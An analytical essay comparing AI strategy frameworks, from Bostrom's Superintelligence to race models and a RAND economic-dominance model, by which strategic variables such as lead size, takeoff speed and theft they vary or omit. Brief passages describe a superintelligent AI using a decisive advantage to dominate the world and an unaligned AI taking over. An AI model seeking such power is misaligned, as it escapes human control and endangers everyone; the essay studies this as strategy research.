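# Which strategic variables AI strategy frameworks include and omit

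## What a strategic variable is and how to tell whether a framework uses it

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies and other actors should do about the arrival of very capable AI. Much of it takes the form of frameworks: books, papers and scenarios that describe how events might go and what to do in response. Frameworks from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) onward give very different advice. Some authors want the leading developer to press ahead, while others want an international halt. They disagree about facts and values. They also differ in which features of the world they treat as variable, and this explains more of their disagreement than a reader might notice.

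A strategic variable is a feature of the world that affects which strategy is best. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book on a planning method from the US research organization RAND, uses the example of dinner on a restaurant patio. Rain would force a new plan, so the weather is a strategic variable for the diners, but the color of the napkins is not.

The closest published term is "strategic parameters", from *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Maas (2023). Maas defines them as features of the world that "significantly determine the strategic nature of the advanced AI governance challenge", and says they also determine which interventions are appropriate or viable. Maas's earlier list, in *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, includes takeoff speeds, advance warning signs and the distribution of AI programs. Twelve variables make a workable checklist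 for comparing frameworks, though the choice of twelve is a judgment. The date at which very capable AI arrives, for instance, is an obvious candidate for a thirteenth.

### Lead size, takeoff speed and offense–defense balance

The simplest maps of AI strategy rest on three variables. One is lead size, which is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next developer, usually measured in months. The figure depends a good deal on the measure used, so an author who writes "a six-month lead" has already chosen what to measure. On a general capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found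 a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. These figures compare two classes of model, and the gap between two particular developers may be smaller or larger.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe two ways of measuring it. Bostrom uses clock time, calling a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or more. The researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, which would still be extremely rapid growth by historical standards. Two authors who write "slow takeoff" can therefore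 mean quite different scenarios. A third approach is to measure the time between named milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) can be used this way because it forecasts dates for steps from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

The size of a developer's lead means little unless we know the takeoff speed. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every year. A developer six months ahead is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival by that measure. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the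 world. In the historical cases from Bostrom's book that Katja Grace summarizes in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead. Whether a lead of that size would be decisive in AI depends largely on takeoff speed.

The offense–defense balance is whether a given level of technology makes attacking or defending easier. The term comes from military studies, where, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), it refers to how much each side must invest to win, relative to the other. The balance can change as total investment grows. The same paper describes a 2019 analysis of cybersecurity by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that extra spending tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. The balance can also be hard to steer, because the same tool often helps both sides. The *International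 AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of vulnerability-finding software, which defenders can use to patch flaws and attackers can use to exploit them.

Some writers doubt that the offense-defense balance matters for strategy in the way the simple maps suggest. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) separates several meanings of the term, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the task. It argues that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the goal in either case is to push it further toward defense. If this is right, the balance is not a strategic variable for the paper's purpose, because a different value would not change the advice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for deterrence between states, gives advice that does depend on the value. It recommends spreading defense-dominant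 technology widely and restricting catastrophic offense-dominant technology. This view is more convincing for decisions about what to release, because a developer cannot take back a published model.

### The other nine variables

The number of near-peer developers is the number of rivals close enough to overtake the leader if it pauses. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models in a review of 2025. To slow down safely, a leader needs an agreement with every close rival, so a leader with three must get all three to sign instead of just one.

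Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. It largely determines how much safety work is needed before the next step. Security against theft is how well a developer protects its algorithms and its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. A thief who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

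Verification is checking that a rival is keeping to an agreement. The easier it is, the more two distrustful parties can safely promise each other.

The leader's intentions are what the front-runner means to do with its lead, such as using it to work on safety or to take power. Legitimacy is whether the front-runner has the authority to do this and whether others accept that authority. The two can vary independently, since a company may mean well without any mandate and an elected government may mean harm. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives each its own axis. One is whether some actor deliberately aims at the outcome, and the other is whether that actor is authorized to use the capability for this purpose. The paper applies both axes to scenarios in which power becomes concentrated, and neither to scenarios in which humans lose control of AI.

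Warning events are incidents or demonstrations that alert governments and the public before the most dangerous systems exist. A strategy that needs strong political support may have to wait for one.

Diffusion is the spread of an ability through firms, armies and the wider economy once it exists. Readers easily confuse it with takeoff speed, but Sarma and colleagues distinguish the two. With rapid takeoff and slow diffusion, laboratories would make fast progress that outsiders could hardly see, while gradual takeoff with rapid diffusion could transform the economy without any dramatic jump in ability.

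States outside the leading pair are all the countries other than the United States and China. They may control parts of the chip supply chain, and they can join an agreement, refuse it, or host developers who want to escape it.

### Varied, assumed or absent

An author can treat a variable in three ways. It is varied if the author considers several values, assumed if the author fixes one value, and absent if the author does not mention it. For example, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* varies alignment difficulty. It favors cooperative development of AI when alignment is easy and AI will take longer to arrive, and shows how the case for other strategies, including a global moratorium, strengthens or weakens as those conditions change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) assumes a value for the same variable. It states that alignment is a hard technical problem and bases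 a research agenda on that claim.

Showing that a framework omits a variable takes more care than showing that it includes one. One author discusses theft under "espionage" and another under "information security", so only a search of the full text for both the word and the idea can show that theft is missing. Many authors also assume a value for a variable without saying so. Classifying their frameworks then requires interpretation, and readers may reasonably disagree.

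A further test of whether a framework uses a variable, rather than only mentioning it, is whether a different value would change the advice. The test comes from the RAND planning method. The 1993 report *Assumption-Based Planning*, by Dewar, Builder and colleagues, calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organization's plans. Dewar's later book calls such assumptions "load-bearing", and "vulnerable" if future events could overturn them. If an author discusses alignment difficulty on every page but gives the same advice for every level of difficulty, the framework doesn't use that variable.

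Dewar worries most about assumptions that planners do not know they have made. In 1987, analysts using the method found that a proposed US military doctrine depended on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable and later became safer, but once the analysts had pointed it out, the planners changed the doctrine to address how to keep the lead.

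Fixing a strategic variable at one value can mislead as much as omitting it, because either way the advice fits only some of the worlds that might come about. A reader who finds the variable discussed at length may not notice that the author has considered only one value of it. Fixing a value can also remove options. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post about what to do if powerful AI arrives soon, observed that the post assumes governments will not react in time. The commenter thought this plausible, but the plan then leaves out work that might bring the US government in, which makes the assumption more likely to come true.

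The risk from each assumption also accumulates. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, and argues that the whole plan fails if any one of them does. To illustrate with a figure that is not from the post, if each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be about 43%. Every author has to fix some values, since twelve variables with only two values each already give 4,096 combinations, and this is one reason to keep a list short. But an author can say which values are fixed, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* does in an appendix, so that a reader who doubts one of them knows which advice to discount.

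### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a developer is six months ahead of its only close rival. Its next system could be dangerous, and its safety team wants to stop building more capable models until it has done more alignment work. The rival will keep going at its usual pace. The developer can pause and stay ahead if the alignment work takes less time than the rival needs to catch up.

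| Case | Stated lead | Time the rival needs to catch up | Safety work needed | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier alignment, good security | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3 |
| Harder alignment, good security | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | −6 |
| Easier alignment, theft | 6 months | 1 month | 3 months | −2 |

With three months of work to do, the developer should slow down and do it. It will still be ahead at the end.

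If the safety work needs twelve months, the rival catches up when the work is half finished. A developer that pauses alone then loses the lead to a rival that may have done no safety work. A better option is to find the time another way, most obviously through an agreement that both sides will pause. Whether that is worth attempting depends on whether each side can verify that the other has paused.

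In the theft case, the safety work again takes only three months, but the rival has copied the developer's models and can catch up in one month. Faster safety research would help only if it cut the work to less than a month. The developer's first priority is security, which it should have started working on earlier.

An author who used only the three simple variables would describe all of these cases the same way, with a six-month lead and the takeoff speed and offense–defense balance that the example started with. The six-month figure is arguably wrong in the third case, where the lead is really one month, but nobody would know to correct it without asking about theft.

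The third case also depends on the rival being able to make progress by itself. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a leading AI company, considers what happens if Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms. An early slowdown is then "basically free", because the follower also slows down when it has less to copy. In the invented example, a rival that could only copy would still be a month behind after a three-month pause. Poor security can therefore be a reason for or against a pause, depending on how much progress the rival can make without copying.

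Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, similarly sorts real plans by political will and the time for safety work that goes with it. Plan A allows ten years, with strong international cooperation. Plan B allows one to three years, with help from the US government. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. The invented three-month task would fit into most of Plan C's range, but the twelve-month task would need at least Plan B. A developer that found alignment harder than expected would therefore have to seek a government's help as well as more researchers.

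### Why the purpose of a document matters

The frameworks worth comparing include book-length analyses, mathematical models of a race, research agendas, essays on national security, a strategy of deterrence, grids that sort possible futures by two or three questions, and scenarios that follow events month by month. They have different purposes, so an omission that would be a fault in one may be harmless in another. A modeler deliberately holds most variables fixed to work out the effect of changing one. A grid is meant to be understood at a glance. An essayist is usually arguing for one course of action, and has less reason to discuss the conditions under which a different course would be better.

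Forecasts and plans differ the most in how they treat strategic variables. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, and any single story has to settle how large the leading AI project's lead is and whether attempts to steal its models succeed. A planner also has to prepare for other outcomes. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, suggests that strategists aim for a "playbook", which matches different observed states of the world to different plans. The same post describes the opposite approach, nearcasting, in which the analyst assumes that transformative AI will arrive in a world otherwise much like today's. This makes it easier to be concrete about who could do what, and the analyst then asks how the real world is likely to differ.

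Plans also hold some variables fixed. The roadmap summarized in *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1–12 months and is willing to slow down for several months at great cost. Its authors call it a recommendation and say they expect something much less reasonable to happen. These assumptions are a sensible starting point for a company that fits them, but a government that has to prepare for a reckless leading company would need to treat that company's intentions as a variable.

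## Analyses of decisive strategic advantage

Much of AI strategy starts from the worry that one company, country or AI system could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave this worry its standard form by asking whether the leading AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Later authors revisited the question under different assumptions, with one asking whether dominance could follow from a slow takeoff and another whether it could come from economic growth.

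### Why Bostrom expects a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom starts from a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. It includes work by the project's staff, useful work by the rest of the world, and eventually work by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort a given improvement takes. The equation is only qualitative, since nobody has settled how to measure these quantities, but it splits one hard question into two easier ones.

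Progress speeds up if optimization power rises or recalcitrance falls, and Bostrom thinks both could happen around human level. Recalcitrance might fall because unused resources, which Bostrom calls "overhangs", could easily improve the AI. A project whose AI had just proved useful could buy many more computers to run it. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at a computer's speed, could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Optimization power would rise at first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the AI would do more of the work.

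The crossover is the point after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in ability also increases the effort going into the next one. In one illustrative calculation, a system doubles in ability every 18 months while outsiders do nearly all the work. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. The formula reaches infinity at 18 months, so it must stop applying before then. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one.

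Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, found this case weak. *Superintelligence 6* argues that developers would probably use up any easy source of improvement on the way to human level. This objection has held up well, because companies trained language models on much of the public internet long before the models could do most human work. Grace also doubted that a project could easily reach the crossover. If Google made its search tool 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save only 0.05% of its work time. Improving a tool does little to speed up the next improvement until the tool does most of a developer's work.

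### How a lag of months becomes dominance

To estimate how far ahead the leader is likely to be, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country took about 49 months to match the first on the atomic bomb and about one month on human spaceflight. The longest lag, about 60 months, was for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

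These lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. In a fast takeoff, the first project would therefore probably finish before the second had started. In a slow takeoff, several projects would be in takeoff at the same time. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome, and Bostrom gives an example in which the leader wins even though the two takeoffs overlap. The leader is six months ahead, and a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader then has superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and can use that time to disable the rival.

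The table uses the growth formula to show the same thing in numbers for a hypothetical rival that follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months later. Ability at the crossover is set to 1.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader's ability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
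| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.8 | About 260 |

The lead is six months in every row. For the first year the leader is at most a little over twice as capable as its rival, which does not look much like dominance. Nearly all of the gap opens in the last few months. A government that waited for clear evidence of dominance would have very little time left to act.

The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom does consider copying, which helps followers, and the risk that a government will break up or seize the leading project. But a follower that is too far behind may not understand what it copies, and a leader that is far enough ahead could stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. An AI system might also keep secrets better than a company, because it has no disgruntled employees whom competitors could bribe.

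In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### What else is in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom also asks whether a leader would use its advantage to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Summaries of the book often leave this question out. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world with it. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it.

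Human leaders with a decisive strategic advantage have several reasons not to use it. Conquest uses up resources and its results are hard to predict, and most people would not risk everything they have for a small chance of much more. Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the other twenty-five. A superintelligent AI acting as a single agent might have none of these worries, so Bostrom considers it more likely than a human organization to use its advantage.

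Governments also play a larger part than the takeoff argument suggests. Bostrom expects them to nationalize any project they believe is close to takeoff, but thinks intelligence agencies might miss the signs or politicians might ignore them. A project that needed a lot of equipment would be easier to monitor. Bostrom says that AI research needs only a personal computer, which is no longer true of research on the most capable systems.

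Chapter 11 covers "multipolar" outcomes, in which no single power takes control. It discusses what happens to wages and whether the world might later unite by treaty. Chapter 14 covers differential technological development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, it discusses whether faster hardware progress is desirable and whether people should promote whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Chapter 15 covers what people should do now, including further strategic analysis and building the capacity to act on it.

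The part of chapter 14 on collaboration is the most important addition for comparing frameworks. *Superintelligence 28* summarizes its point: when several projects are close together and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom had studied this race dynamic in a formal model with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. It complicates chapter 5, where the danger is that one project gets too far ahead. Keeping the leading projects close together might reduce that danger, but chapter 14 gives a reason to fear a close race unless the projects cooperate.

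### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one project could dominate the world even if progress is gradual, a possibility that many people who expected gradual progress thought they could dismiss. He accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still estimates at least a 30% chance that a single project will be able to gain a decisive advantage if it chooses to.

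Kokotajlo first considers how large a lead would be enough. He claims that at several points in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years (about four months) when it is 100 times faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner later made a similar claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, where he compares a lead of one to three years to the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

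The second part is about how a project could keep such a lead. Critics had said that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a toy model in which every project can use all public innovations as well as the private ones it has hoarded. The project with the largest private hoard has the most innovations to use, even if it produces only a small part of the world's innovations. This helps it innovate faster, so its hoard also grows faster than its rivals'.

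Innovations can reach competitors through leaks, spies, or products that others can copy. Kokotajlo argues that even if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, innovations would not spread in these ways that much faster, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A project also would not have to sell its discoveries at once, because investors and parent companies already fund AI laboratories through years of losses.

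In the post's main scenario, the leader's one-year lead narrows to six months partway through the takeoff. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times makes them equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30-year threshold. The scenario therefore works only with either the faster end of Christiano's range or a larger lead.

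Kokotajlo later found a more serious flaw, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021). The original post had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader has 300 ideas its rival lacks and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can gain those 300 in under four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 3,000 ideas.

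A leader that makes all its own discoveries can build up its hoard at this rate because its own research also speeds up. But if it discovers only 10% of its new ideas and takes the other 90% from public research, most of the speed-up helps its rivals just as much, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

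One commenter thought the correction left the post's main claim intact. Kokotajlo agreed that a slow takeoff could still lead to dominance, but said the argument now supported something close to the opposite conclusion, since wide participation in AI progress makes dominance less likely. The review still defends the claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough and that leads of this length are fairly common today. It also suggests that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably dominate.

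The correction is the most useful result of the exchange because it identifies a variable that measuring a lead in months leaves out, namely how much of the progress the leader makes by itself. This variable also determines when Bostrom's crossover happens. It matters for policy because, if a leader gets most of its ideas from public research, publishing less might slow everyone down without doing much to protect the leader's position.

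### RAND's model of economic dominance

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks whether ordinary economic forces could make a lead in AI permanent. A decisive economic advantage exists when feedback within the economy keeps widening an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. Because the definition depends on whether the gap is growing, a large but shrinking lead does not qualify.

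The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can fully replace human labor. It tracks three gaps between them: how capable their AI systems are (the technology gap), how widely they use AI (the deployment gap), and how much computing infrastructure they have to run it (the hardware gap). A fourth gap, in capital, matters when investment is slow to respond to higher productivity.

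When hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether a lead lasts. With plain letters in place of the Greek ones, and after any initial head start has faded, they are:

Growth of technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

Growth of deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The letter b stands for how much a country improves its AI by using it, and c for how much improving AI widens its use. The letters a and d describe how each gap changes by itself. They are negative when the follower catches up through imitation, but a becomes positive when better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh imitation. The gaps close only if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c.

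A lead can therefore last for different reasons. If a is positive, the leader pulls away through an intelligence explosion much like Bostrom's. If a and d are both negative, the lead can still grow through what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, in which wide use leads to better AI, which leads to wider use. In one of the report's examples, a and d are both −0.2 while b and c are both 0.9. The lead grows even though the follower copies quickly, because ad (0.04) is much less than bc (0.81). In another example, a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The lead fades because ad (0.0625) is greater than bc (0.005).

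A shortage of chips or electricity can also help the leader keep its advantage. Although the shortage limits how much AI the leader can use, the leader is richer, so it can spend more on new infrastructure and use more AI than the follower. If it learns enough from that extra use, the follower cannot afford to catch up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in about 51% of runs. In about 21% the gap was closing, and in the rest it was growing more slowly. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%. The longer head start hardly changed the share in which the gap closed. In this model, the size of the early lead affects how large the gap becomes, but rarely whether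 the follower catches up.

The 51% figure is a poor guide to how likely dominance is, because the simulations drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About five-eighths of them therefore had a positive *a*, which assumes an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that ended in a 100-fold gap. Roughly 78% of the runs with a positive *a* ended in such a gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The 5% figure is the relevant one for readers who doubt that AI progress will feed on itself. Sytsma presents the results as a description of how competition could work, not as a forecast.

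The difference also matters for what a follower should do. Sytsma tested a policy of "full-stack denial", which slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, starting when the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 12% of the cases with an intelligence explosion and 93% of those without one, although the latter group had only about 80 runs. Acting earlier helped in both groups. In a blog post about the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some cases took only three, and 14.5 years without one.

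### What these works vary, assume and omit

The entries in the table are interpretations. The column for Kokotajlo covers both the 2019 post and the later review.

| Variable | Bostrom | Kokotajlo | Sytsma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Takeoff speed | Varied | Assumed: slow | Varied |
| Offense–defense balance | Assumed: a large enough lead beats any defense | Assumed: a large enough lead beats any defense | Absent |
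| Number of near-peer developers | Varied | Assumed: several | Assumed: one |
| Alignment difficulty | Assumed: high | Varied, briefly | Assumed: solved |
| Security against theft | Varied | Assumed: leaks increase only a little | Absent |
| Verification | Varied | Absent | Absent |
| Leader's intentions | Varied | Varied, briefly | Mentioned, but outside the model |
| Legitimacy | Varied | Absent | Absent |
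| Warning events | Varied, as whether governments notice in time | Absent | Varied, as the income gap at which the follower acts |
| Diffusion through the economy | Varied | Varied, as the share of ideas that become public | Varied |
| States outside the leading pair | Varied | Assumed: coalitions are hard to form | Mentioned, but outside the model |

The 2014 book covers the most variables, partly because of its length, but it covers them unevenly. Takeoff speed gets a chapter and an equation, while legitimacy comes up mainly in remarks about what kind of world government might result. The later works are more precise about how a lead grows or shrinks because they leave out most of the politics.

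The assumption about offense and defense needs closer examination. Bostrom imagines a lead so great that one country could disarm all the others at the press of a button, but he does not estimate in chapter 5 how long that lead would have to be against a state with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo's evidence comes largely from naval and colonial wars, in which the weaker side could not threaten to destroy the stronger side's cities. If a few surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, the necessary lead could be much longer than 0.3 to 3 years. Sytsma avoids the problem by measuring income instead of military power, and leaves open whether a country that is 100 times richer could force its rival to do anything.

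Sytsma's assumption that alignment is solved also has a large effect on the advice. A leader in the model never has to trade speed against safety, so the model can't be used to estimate what the leader would lose by pausing or whether its lead is large enough to allow a pause. Kokotajlo mentions that an AI in the leading project might be unaligned and take over the world itself, but does not ask how much of its lead the project would have to use to prevent this. Only Bostrom's chapter on collaboration connects the size of the lead to how careful developers are.

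## Mathematical models of an AI race

Mathematical models also describe the race in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. Every variable in such a model has to be explicit, so readers can see which ones are missing. Most of the models keep that chapter's trade-off between safety and speed, but they differ on whether rivals should know how far along the others are and whether fear of a disaster would make anyone stop.

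### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

Score = ability − safety level

The team with the highest score wins. Its safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

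Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model also varies the number of teams and the relative weight of ability and risk-taking. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a set maximum, and skipping precautions adds at most 1 to its score. If the maximum is 10, the most able team will usually win however careful it is, but if the maximum is 0.1, the most reckless team will usually win.

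The last variable is information about the teams' ability. A team may know no team's ability, only its own, or every team's. "Racing to the Precipice" describes the first case, in which a team doesn't know even its own ability, as close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

For each case, the paper finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

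### Why the same lead can be safe or dangerous

The result for two teams that know each other's ability takes only a few lines to derive. Call the leader's safety level s, and let the lead be the difference in ability. To win, the follower has to set its own safety level just below s − lead. It then compares two options:

- Overtake the leader. The follower's AI works with a probability of about s − lead, and success is worth 1, so this option is worth about s − lead.
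- Stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, and that is worth 1 − enmity to the follower, so this option is worth s × (1 − enmity).

The follower stays behind if s × (1 − enmity) is at least s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, and no safety level can exceed 1. Therefore:

Leader's safety level = the smaller of 1 and lead ÷ enmity

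Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same formula as a special case of a more general model. They also give the follower's safety level, which is the leader's multiplied by 1 − enmity. Whenever the leader takes any risk, these safety levels put the two scores level, with the leader just winning, so the leader would lose the race if it added precautions.

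The table applies the formula to a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Lead ÷ enmity | Leader's safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The risk varies between rows although the lead is the same, so lead size alone does not determine the risk. In the earlier invented example of a six-month lead, the rival kept to its usual pace whatever the leader did. Here the follower responds to the leader's caution, and a lead that is ample against a friendly rival is far too small against a hostile one. The lead is also measured in precautions instead of months. A lead of 0.2 is equivalent to a fifth of all the precautions a team could take, and converting that into months would require knowing how much time precautions take.

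### What the teams know about each other

Averaging over random abilities gives the overall risk in each information condition. These figures come from the paper's formulas.

| Maximum ability | Enmity | Teams | Risk if teams know nobody's ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
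| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that does not know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. The paper's abstract concludes that more information generally increases the danger, but the paper also notes exceptions. As the last row shows, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own strength when enmity is low and ability matters less.

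The reason is that teams take risks in different situations. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When abilities are public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, however strong both are. As ability becomes more important, the first situation becomes rare much faster than the second.

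More teams usually mean more risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. The exception is a race in which ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, extra teams make a weak team less likely to win.

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, merging teams, and favoring technical approaches in which skipping precautions gains little. They would encourage teams to share information when enmity is low and ability matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, but their model doesn't include agreements, so it cannot be used to weigh this effect against the benefits of secrecy.

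### How later work revised the finding about information

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck play a part. They add decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage in score improves the chance of winning:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead in score))

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 in score, it wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite.

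Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to be worthwhile. Decisiveness also determines whether public information helps. In the paper's main example, with a maximum ability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, states in its abstract that the 2013 result holds only in highly decisive races.

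Information about rivals leads teams to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut corners to win if they find they are close. If luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so the first effect is larger. The revision keeps one part of the 2013 finding, that teams that know nobody's ability, including their own, are at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

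Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical cases. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, and it built them quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. Information can also start a race. The public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, and the space race followed. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

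These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but there are too few of them to test the model. Decisiveness is also hard to measure. One proposal is to judge it by how certain people are about the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and both secrecy and spending had increased. On this reading, AI developers should be open early in a race and secretive near the end. This advice is hard to follow because a government has to know how close the race is to ending before it can tell whether openness or secrecy is appropriate.

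The paper also covers the case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests. Each side then gets less of the benefit from its own precautions, and the risk rises. In another extension, some states care less about disasters than others. A normally careful state takes more risks when racing against a state that cares less.

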